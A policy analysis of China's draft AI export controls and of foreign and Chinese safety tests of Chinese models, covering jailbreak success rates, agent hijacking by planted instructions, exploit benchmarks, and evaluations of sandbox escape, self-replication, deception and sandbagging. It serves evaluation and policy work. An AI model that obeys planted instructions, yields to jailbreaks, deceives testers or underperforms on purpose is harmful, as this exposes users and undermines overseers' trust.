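On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to an export control catalogue that dates from 2001. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a license to export those listed as restricted. Twenty-three of the proposed entries concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

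The restricted entries include the weights, source code and design of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by October 20 was estimated to have met the first condition, and the largest had used about a fifth of the amount specified. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had met the second. The third is vague because the ministries did not say whose rankings count, and under it a model could need a license for being among the safest in the world. The conditions identify valuable models. Dangerous models will often be among them,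 but the draft does not require anyone to determine whether a model is dangerous.

One prohibited entry, much closer to frontier risk, covers AI that generates malicious code, disguises it from security software, meets set performance levels, and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, adds that the benchmarks include escaping from sandboxes and self-replication, both of which TC260 warns about in its framework. This appears to be the nearest Beijing has come to a legal limit on a frontier capability. It would apply only to exports, so a company could still develop and use such a system in China.

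The draft's AI entries do not cover biology. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them as laboratory methods in the biomedical section. No entry specifically covers a model that could explain those techniques to a novice, although Huang's proposal would have covered one.

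The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves China, as the commerce ministry explained in its answers to reporters.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's app or programming interface, or a light version on the user's device | No export control |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic license |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
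| The developer installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary license |
| The technology is already public | No export control |

The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous technology from non-state actors, but publication gets almost the most lenient treatment, even though it makes a model available to all of them. A foreign bank would have to wait for a license before a Chinese company could install a large model on the bank's machines, but anyone could download the same model once its developer had published it. However, the automatic license applies only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish a model that fell under the malicious-code prohibition.

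The exemption for public technology weakens even this limit, because it also covers prohibited technologies. Any weights that are public when the rules take effect remain exempt. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies an incentive to rush to release large models before then.

It is not yet clear how automatic the licenses would be in practice. China has no automatic licensing procedure for technology, and for imported goods the wait is usually ten working days, according to Colville. He expects the ministries mainly to monitor open releases, but points out that they could later use the same mechanism to delay or block them. Schaefer is more pessimistic. The commerce ministry has a record of slow approvals, most notably for rare earths, and she says it would need security tests done by others to decide whether a model was safe. Similarly, data exports stalled because officials had to approve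 "safe" data without a good definition of it.

### The part already in force

The public comment period closed on November 15. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal on December 3. But since October 16, companies have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies. Registration covers selling a technology abroad, allowing foreigners to use it (including by licensing model weights), and a change of ownership to a foreign party. Companies decide for themselves whether a planned export requires registration.

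The form requires the recipient, the intended use, a technology code and a secrecy grade. It also has a space for exports without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. ChinaTalk mentions no safety test among the form's contents. Officials will therefore learn who is publishing which models, but apparently not whether a model can write malware.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by October 22, according to the state broadcaster's commentary account, quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently, two days earlier. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the new system was painless, and its account did not name the products the companies had registered. Still, its report is the best evidence that an official measure changed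 how Chinese companies release AI, though only the paperwork changed and the process took less than a week.

### Misuse, know-how or bargaining

The ministry's stated reasons point to concern about misuse. It said the controls would prevent abuse and keep AI under human control, repeating Xi's language from July. The malicious-code entry fits that aim. Officials had also seen an American company's agents attack Hugging Face that month, but the talks with developers began in June, so the attack can only have added to an existing concern.

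Most of the AI entries make better sense as protection for Chinese know-how. They cover chip design, large computing clusters, and methods for training models and running them efficiently. The registration rules concern ownership and control, and ChinaTalk reads them as a response to Meta's attempt to buy the agent developer Manus. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said openly that the draft aimed to keep core technology from flowing out of China. The lenient treatment of open weights is consistent with this aim, because Chinese companies that publish weights usually keep their training data and training code to themselves, and a rule can protect those secrets without restricting open release.

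Beijing may have issued the draft to bargain with Washington, but this motive is harder to establish. The draft came three weeks after Xi's state visit and about a month before his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, and the two sides could negotiate over an unfinished rule. Past additions to the catalogue have mostly been technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing, so restricting them could put pressure on other countries. But the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. On November 24 Beijing extended by two months its pause on controls on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). There is no sign that it offered a similar pause on the AI rules, or that Washington asked for one.

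The ministry also promised members of WAICO, the organization Xi launched in July, extra help with technology exports for joint projects. This would give Beijing something to offer friendly governments, but it has little to do with safety, since a dangerous model is no less dangerous in a member state than elsewhere.

### Did officials change what the companies did?

The evidence that officials influenced the timing of releases is weak. Moonshot's wait was eleven days before the draft and twelve days after it. If officials had wanted a longer interval for security checks, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been an obvious model to start with. Zhipu is a more likely case of influence, because it took part in the reported meetings and moved from an open release in June to a staged one in August. But the reports of those meetings are about exports and leaks, not safety tests, and Zhipu could have made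 the same decision after seeing how well GLM-5.3 could hack.

The cyberattack limits match the draft more closely. The ministries would prohibit the export of AI that writes and disguises malicious code, but only restrict AI that finds vulnerabilities. Alibaba and Tencent say they made much the same distinction when training Qwen4-Max and Hy4. Both said so after October 16, and Moonshot launched its limited Kimi one week after that date, which is too little time to retrain a large model. However, the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so some of them probably knew what to expect.

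Moonshot also had a direct commercial reason to stay below the prohibited level, because it publishes its weights and has many users abroad. Alibaba had less reason to worry about Qwen4-Max, since foreigners use it only as a hosted service. But the ministry mentioned only restricted models in its exemption for hosted services, so Alibaba could not be sure the exemption would cover a model with prohibited skills.

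The same facts have other possible explanations. Security engineers everywhere distinguish attack from defense, so the three companies did not need a ministry to teach them the distinction. Their models may also have already been well below the draft's performance levels, making the limits unnecessary for export. Moonshot also had to consider American sanctions. None of the three is known to have cited the export rules as its reason.

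The final rules could provide better evidence of a link between Beijing's safety message and release decisions, which is currently inferred from timing. Such evidence would include the commerce ministry refusing to license a named model because of its hacking capabilities, or asking its developer for cyber test results before granting a license.

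## Tests by foreign governments and independent researchers

Foreign evaluators have tested models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba since early 2025. Their work already includes some cyber test results that a ministry could consult before licensing a Chinese model. DeepSeek's models complied with nearly every harmful request when government testers used a common jailbreak. Zhipu's newest tested model did better, and there is little evidence on Moonshot's and Alibaba's models. The best American models were much harder to misuse, but some Western open-weight models did as badly as the Chinese ones.

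### What an attack success rate can prove

The best-known attack success rate for a Chinese model is DeepSeek R1's 100 percent. At the end of January 2025, researchers from the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. Using a program that searches for a jailbreak for each request, they got R1 to comply with all 50. According to Cisco, the assessment cost less than $50.

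R1 complied with all 50 requests, which puts the 95 percent lower bound on its true compliance rate at about 94 percent. If a model complies with a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it complies with 50 in a row is *p*<sup>50</sup>, which falls below 5 percent once *p* is less than about 0.94. The bound applies only to requests like those in HarmBench and to the attack program used in this test, so it does not predict how R1 would respond to ordinary customers.

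The same sample gives a much less precise estimate for a model in the middle of the range. Fortune (2025) compared R1's result with 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview, or 13 of 50 requests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 40 percent. That range is still far below R1's rate, but a test of this size could not rank two models that scored 26 and 36 percent.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other models in the comparison as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers commenting on Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1 in Cisco's chart. DeepSeek later rated R1 as about level with GPT-4o, which the chart does not flatly contradict.

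Cisco counted a request as a success if its program found any jailbreak that worked, however many it had tried. Its figure therefore cannot be compared with one from a test that allows a single attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that complies with a request one time in a hundred. A single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98 percent. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored 89 and 31 percent. That comparison used the best of 392 answers for the researchers' own method and a single answer for the other.

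It is useful to test an attack both once, to simulate a curious user who gives up after a refusal, and repeatedly, to simulate an attacker who keeps going. In its work on AI agents, CAISI concluded that testing each attack several times may give more realistic results. Rankings are fair only if every model faces the same number of attempts.

Scoring adds another source of error, because software usually decides whether an answer counts as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both comply half the time. Software that classifies 80 percent of each model's answers correctly could still score one at 60 percent and the other at 46, if it mostly mistakes refusals for compliance in the first and compliance for refusals in the second. Chinese and American models may well refuse in different styles, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

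### Who tested what

Besides refusal and dangerous-capability tests, foreign evaluators run hijacking tests. In a hijacking attack, as CAISI defines it, an outsider plants instructions in the emails, documents or websites that an agent reads, and the test measures whether the agent obeys them. The three kinds of result are best read separately, because a weak model that never refuses may do little harm, and an agent that is easy to hijack mainly endangers its own user.

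CAISI has published most of the government tests. The private testers include Cisco, which sells security products for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need them. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's second study, covers eight open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by the safety research organization FAR.AI, reports a test of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

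| Test | Chinese models | Access | Compared with | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Not stated | Five American models | 50 harmful requests |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Downloaded weights | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco), November 2025 | Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5-Air | Prompts only | Five Western open-weight models | 1,024 single prompts per model, plus longer conversations |
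| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Presumably downloaded weights | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Downloaded weights | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Nine capability benchmarks |
| Struppek and colleagues (FAR.AI), May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own service | None | Number of requests not stated |
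| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Claude and GPT models, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Includes 30 malicious cyber requests and 10 exploit tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hosted model, before the weights came out | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | 41 exploit tasks and 10 attempts at a simulated network attack |

### Refusing harmful requests

In September 2025 CAISI gave DeepSeek's models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models, and was still the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges from the full report of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models, in tests that included requests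 about phishing and malware. Sampling error or a careless judge alone cannot explain a gap this wide.

DeepSeek's results vary with the test, however. Two months later, Chang and colleagues found that V3.1 complied with 18 percent of single adversarial prompts and that 80 percent of attacks spread over a conversation succeeded. In CAISI's test, V3.1 presumably complied with at least 94 percent of requests, since that was the rate for R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested. The two studies used different requests and jailbreaks and allowed different numbers of attempts, so both sets of figures can be accurate.

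When Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May 2026, it refused every direct harmful request involving cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain. Each of three attacks took the testers between 15 minutes and two and a half hours and required no expertise in machine learning. The jailbroken model remained almost as capable in biology, chemistry and coding.

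This is the clearest contradiction of Beijing's claim that developers prevent misuse. DeepSeek has evidently trained V4-Pro to recognize dangerous requests, but the training works only when people ask openly. DeepSeek may have prepared mainly for China's filing standard, which requires no jailbreak tests. That is only a guess, since poorly protected models from other countries can show the same pattern.

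CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, each one changes the score by more than three percentage points, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

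The protection applied only to openly malicious requests. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten long tasks that involved writing working exploits for known flaws in a web browser component, the model never refused. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about one time in eighteen. Defenders also have legitimate uses for such exploits. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

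GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored only compliance and detail in this test, not whether the answers were correct.

### Agents that obey planted instructions

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The same ratio could come from rates of 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. Ticong gives one pair of rates, reporting that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

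GLM-5.2 again did much better. In its 2026 test, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, used one set of trials to find the best attack for each situation, and then measured that attack on fresh trials so that lucky results would not inflate its success rate. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that keeps adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

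Zhipu has a commercial reason to work on this, because a business customer loses money when an agent leaks its passwords. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to work on reward hacking.

### Dangerous capability

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about two months behind. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it included tasks that no developer could have trained on. On a set of hacking puzzles, it estimated that V4-Pro scored 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Its report contained no refusal or hijacking results, although CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4's safeguards as a comparison for GLM-5.2.

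The disagreement about how far V4 trails the best American models matters for safety because developers often use a model's weakness as an excuse for publishing few safety tests. DeepSeek cannot easily advertise V4 as close to those models and also treat it as too weak to need such tests.

Kimi K3, tested in July, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking that the two governments had seen, but it was still well behind the leading models. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the collection of browser flaws from which CAISI drew its ten tasks for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

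UK AISI and CAISI also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it access and told it to.

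Even careful benchmark results vary with the test set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of July 8, with an error of about one point, and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A difference of two or three points between two models in separate reports is therefore not evidence that one is more dangerous.

UK AISI studied the wider gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks that month. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes its warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's leading abilities may become available without the same safeguards. The lag protects the public for some months, whatever Chinese developers do about safety. No test in the table measured whether a Chinese model could give accurate help with a biological weapon, so no foreign tester has checked Tencent's and Alibaba's own statements on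 biology and other dangerous tasks.

### Western open-weight models in the same tests

Most of these comparisons set Chinese models with downloadable weights against American models that run behind their developers' filters. Chang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing only open-weight models, all with the same prompts.

| Model | Developer's country | Success with a single prompt | Success over a conversation |
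|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | United States | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | United States | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The three Chinese models averaged 12.7 percent with single prompts, about the same as the five Western models' 13.3 percent. Over longer conversations, the Chinese average was 71 percent and the Western average 60 percent, but the differences between individual developers were much larger. Mistral's and Meta's models did worse than all three Chinese models over a conversation, and GLM-4.5-Air did better than Microsoft's Phi-4. Gemma's good score may partly reflect its small size, since such a small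 model may be unable to give a harmful answer that would count.

Chang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the developers' priorities. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in the technical reports for these models, and Meta left much of it to the businesses that build on Llama. Google and OpenAI described steps to make malicious retraining harder. This explanation fits the scores, but the study cannot separate the effect of priorities from the effects of the models' size and age.

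Closed Western models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Cisco tested 15 of them in May 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded 7.9 to 88.3 percent of the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, above those of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.1 in the earlier study, but its rate fell to 43.5 percent with reasoning mode on. The rate was 73.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different numbers of prompts, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

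An evaluator could therefore portray Chinese models as dangerous by comparing them with Claude, or defend them by comparing them with Grok or Mistral. The UK government says that the safeguards of every system UK AISI had tested by its first trends report could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied across companies.

### CAISI's mandate and its choice of baselines

CAISI's work on Chinese models has an open political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". CAISI lists guarding against foreign regulation of American technology among its duties. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

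The mandate's effect is clearest in which developers CAISI reports on. It publishes reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but has no equivalent instruction to report on Mistral or xAI, whose models did badly in Cisco's tests. Someone who read only CAISI's reports could conclude that poor safeguards are a specifically Chinese problem.

In its 2026 refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI ran Claude and GPT models with the filters their developers switch on for the public, but ran the Chinese models without any. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers, because the weights come without filters. But it is a poor way to compare how well Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 and Anthropic trained Claude, because the filters account for some of the American models' scores. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services could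 give different results.

Struppek and colleagues, who have no government mandate, tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service and broke its safeguards at least 98 percent of the time, despite any protection DeepSeek had added there. OpenAI's gpt-oss also has public weights, so if it was among the models behind the American range of 5 to 12 percent in 2025, filters cannot be the only cause of the gap.

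CAISI has also published results that Beijing would welcome. It said GLM-5.2 was probably more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models, and found V4-Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its headline figure in 2025 used DeepSeek's most secure model, although the others would have looked worse. It also reproduced some of the Chinese developers' published scores to rule out faults in its own set-up. CAISI's mandate seems to have influenced its choice of targets and its press statements more than its measurements.

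Britain took part in the Kimi K3 test, and UK AISI agreed that the model's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work. This makes the result harder to dismiss as trade policy, because restricting Chinese models could hurt British start-ups. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy American restrictions on these models, because its start-ups need cheap open-weight AI.

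### Improvement from version to version

To see whether a company's safeguards improve, an evaluator has to give its successive models the same test. CAISI came closest to doing this with DeepSeek in 2025. It found R1-0528 slightly more secure than the original R1, but V3.1, released about three months later, was less secure than R1-0528. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have trained that version to refuse more requests of every kind, in which case its better security score would owe more to content control than to concern about hackers. Results from one model are too little evidence to tell whether this happened.

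DeepSeek's later models show little sign of progress. FAR.AI's fastest attack on V4-Pro was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2, and it worked without any change. A company can easily test a new model against known jailbreaks before release, but DeepSeek either did not do so or released V4-Pro anyway.

No single test covered both of Zhipu's models, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-5.2, but each did better than the other Chinese models in its own test. Zhipu became less open over the same period. It published safety benchmark results for GLM-4.5 and admitted "room for improvement", but reported none for GLM-5.2's safeguards, so CAISI had no company figures to compare with its own.

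Moonshot's record is harder to interpret because the tests changed with each model. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship. The model agreed with about 26 percent of official Chinese talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. That difference suggests Moonshot adapted the model to China's content rules, but it isn't evidence about jailbreaks. The K3 assessment covered only hacking. The only Alibaba model with refusal scores in these tests is Qwen3-32B, from 2025.

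All of these evaluators published their results before Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced their limits on cyberattack skills in autumn 2026. UK AISI and CAISI could check Moonshot's claim by running ExploitBench and the simulated network attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can now download. If Moonshot's limits work, K3.1 Pro should score below K3's 32 percent on ExploitBench and stop before step 17 of the simulated attack, while doing at least as well as K3 on ordinary programming.

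## Tests by Chinese evaluators

Three Chinese evaluators run programs that could also check Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAICT tests models with the help of the AIIA. Concordia AI scores Chinese and foreign models by risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. All three have found weaknesses similar to those in the foreign tests. But CAICT withholds most of the models' names, and there is no public evidence that a developer has delayed or changed a model because of a score from any of these programs.

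### CAICT's benchmark and its coding test

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the first version covered a fairly wide range of topics, including "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", both close to the topic of loss of control. That year CAICT also tested how well models withstood adversarial attacks. By May 2025 the benchmark's regular update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. In results CAICT published later, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

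CAICT tested for misuse again in July 2025, this time on 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests for malicious rewrites of existing code and rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks.

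CAICT's test covers a danger that the CAC's compulsory filing standard can miss, because the standard doesn't require testers to try jailbreaks or ask about malware. However, CAICT's figures summarize results from models that may differ greatly in ability, and an attack program that runs would not necessarily get past a competent defender.

CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher, or three times as high, under "inducement attacks" (attempts to coax it into misbehaving). The finding as ChinAI quotes it does not include the starting rate, so the severity is unclear. A rise from 1 to 3 percent would be a small flaw, but a rise from 20 to 60 percent would mean the safeguards are close to useless.

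CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a user might read forbidden material there even if the final answer contains none. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". Ant Group's affiliate Alibaba competes with DeepSeek.

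### Hidden names and voluntary entry

In the published counts, only four of the 15 coding models got one of the two best ratings, so even if Alibaba made all four, at least five of its nine models were medium or high risk. No similar conclusion can be drawn about DeepSeek or Zhipu, because either company's models could all have been among the best four or could have included the two worst.

Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and naming the two high-risk models would have told criminals which ones to download. But anonymity also prevents businesses from avoiding those two when they choose a coding model, and their developer can leave them unfixed without losing customers. To limit the risk of helping criminals, CAICT could give developers time to fix their models before naming them, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

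Companies chose which models to enter in CAICT's 2026 round, which was scheduled for June and July and was to end with certificates and published results. CAICT did not need the companies' permission to test open coding models in 2025, since anyone can download them, but a closed model such as Qwen4-Max is harder to examine thoroughly without its developer's help. The 2026 round was also scheduled too early to include GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, which all came out after July.

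The round included tests of coding models, smartphones with AI features, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. ChinAI also highlighted a test of how much coding an AI system can do on its own, which bears on how independently it can act. None of the tests ChinAI mentioned concerned biological weapons. CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

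### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four types of risk: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly. Concordia AI combines the capability and safety scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for models that are both capable and poorly safeguarded.

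A simplified formula shows how an index of this kind works. Let capability *C* and safety *S* each run from 0 to 100, and let safeguards reduce the risk *R* in proportion to their score:

*R* = *C* × (1 − *S*/100)

A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 50 has a risk score of 30. If its successor scores 90 on capability and still 50 on safety, the risk score rises to 45, although the developer has not weakened any safeguard. The developer would have to raise the safety score to about 67 to bring the risk score back to 30. Beijing's claim that safeguards keep pace with capability can be read as a promise that the risk score will not rise. Concordia AI's first report suggests that developers in general were not achieving this, since reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

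An index like this can also give the same score to models that pose different dangers. A model with a capability of 30 and no safeguards has a risk of 30, the same as the successor after its improvement. But users can remove the safeguards from open weights, which would triple the successor's risk to 90 and leave the weaker model's at 30. A fair index would have to discount the safety scores of open models.

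In the year before the first report, the highest risk index recorded rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. These figures reflect the riskiest model released so far, so they cannot fall even if every later model is safer. Results for individual model families are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined in cyber, biological and chemical risk. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk, and xAI's Grok rose steeply in loss of control.

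The decline is good news for three Chinese developers, but it did not extend to loss of control. Their safeguards also remained weaker than the best American ones. Concordia AI tested models against 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80. Of all models, 35 percent refused fewer than a fifth of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

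Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss of control, because a model that lies may misreport its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50. Such a test is useful but indirect, because a model could pass it and still ignore a stop command.

On May 29, 2026, Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards had improved over the first quarter while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Commercial incentives could explain the difference, since developers can train against known jailbreaks and embarrassing answers spread quickly online. If models became more capable over that quarter, stagnant loss-of-control safety would also mean that risk rose.

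Version 2.0 of the platform came out on July 19, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That would be a much faster increase than the 17 to 50 percent in the year before the first report. Part of the jump may come from the new version, since different benchmarks or a different formula can change an index even when the models are the same. Some of it is probably real, because the British and American testers also found that month that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model they had seen. A threshold is more useful to developers than a ranking because a company can promise in advance what it will do when a model crosses it. No company is known to have made such a promise about this threshold.

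### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using the yellow and red lines from the framework it had written with Concordia AI. Six of the models came from Alibaba, two came from DeepSeek, and the other ten were American or French. The laboratory tested none from Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance, and none of its own.

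| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking puzzles, and turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Fixing laboratory protocols, dangerous knowledge, refusals | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
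| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

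No model reached a red zone. The most troubling result was in biology and chemistry, where the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled access. Many of those models already had public weights. The laboratory also found that newer models' safety scores had gradually declined in cyber offense, persuasion and collusion.

That same month, CAICT rated two coding models as high risk in much the same area where the laboratory found every model below the yellow line. CAICT tested whether an unskilled person could get harmful code from a model, while the laboratory tested whether a model could carry out an attack by itself. Both results may be right, because a model can write malware for anyone who asks and still be poor at carrying out attacks by itself. But a developer who read only the laboratory's result could easily conclude that its coding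 models needed no further work.

Later in 2025 the laboratory helped build a harder cyber test, PACEbench, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Models had to attack networks of several machines, find the vulnerable ones, chain flaws together and get past real defenses. AI Safety in China reports that seven leading models solved some simple tasks but did much worse on networks, and that none got past defenses such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the British network in 2026, but that network had no defenders, so the result does not directly contradict their conclusion.

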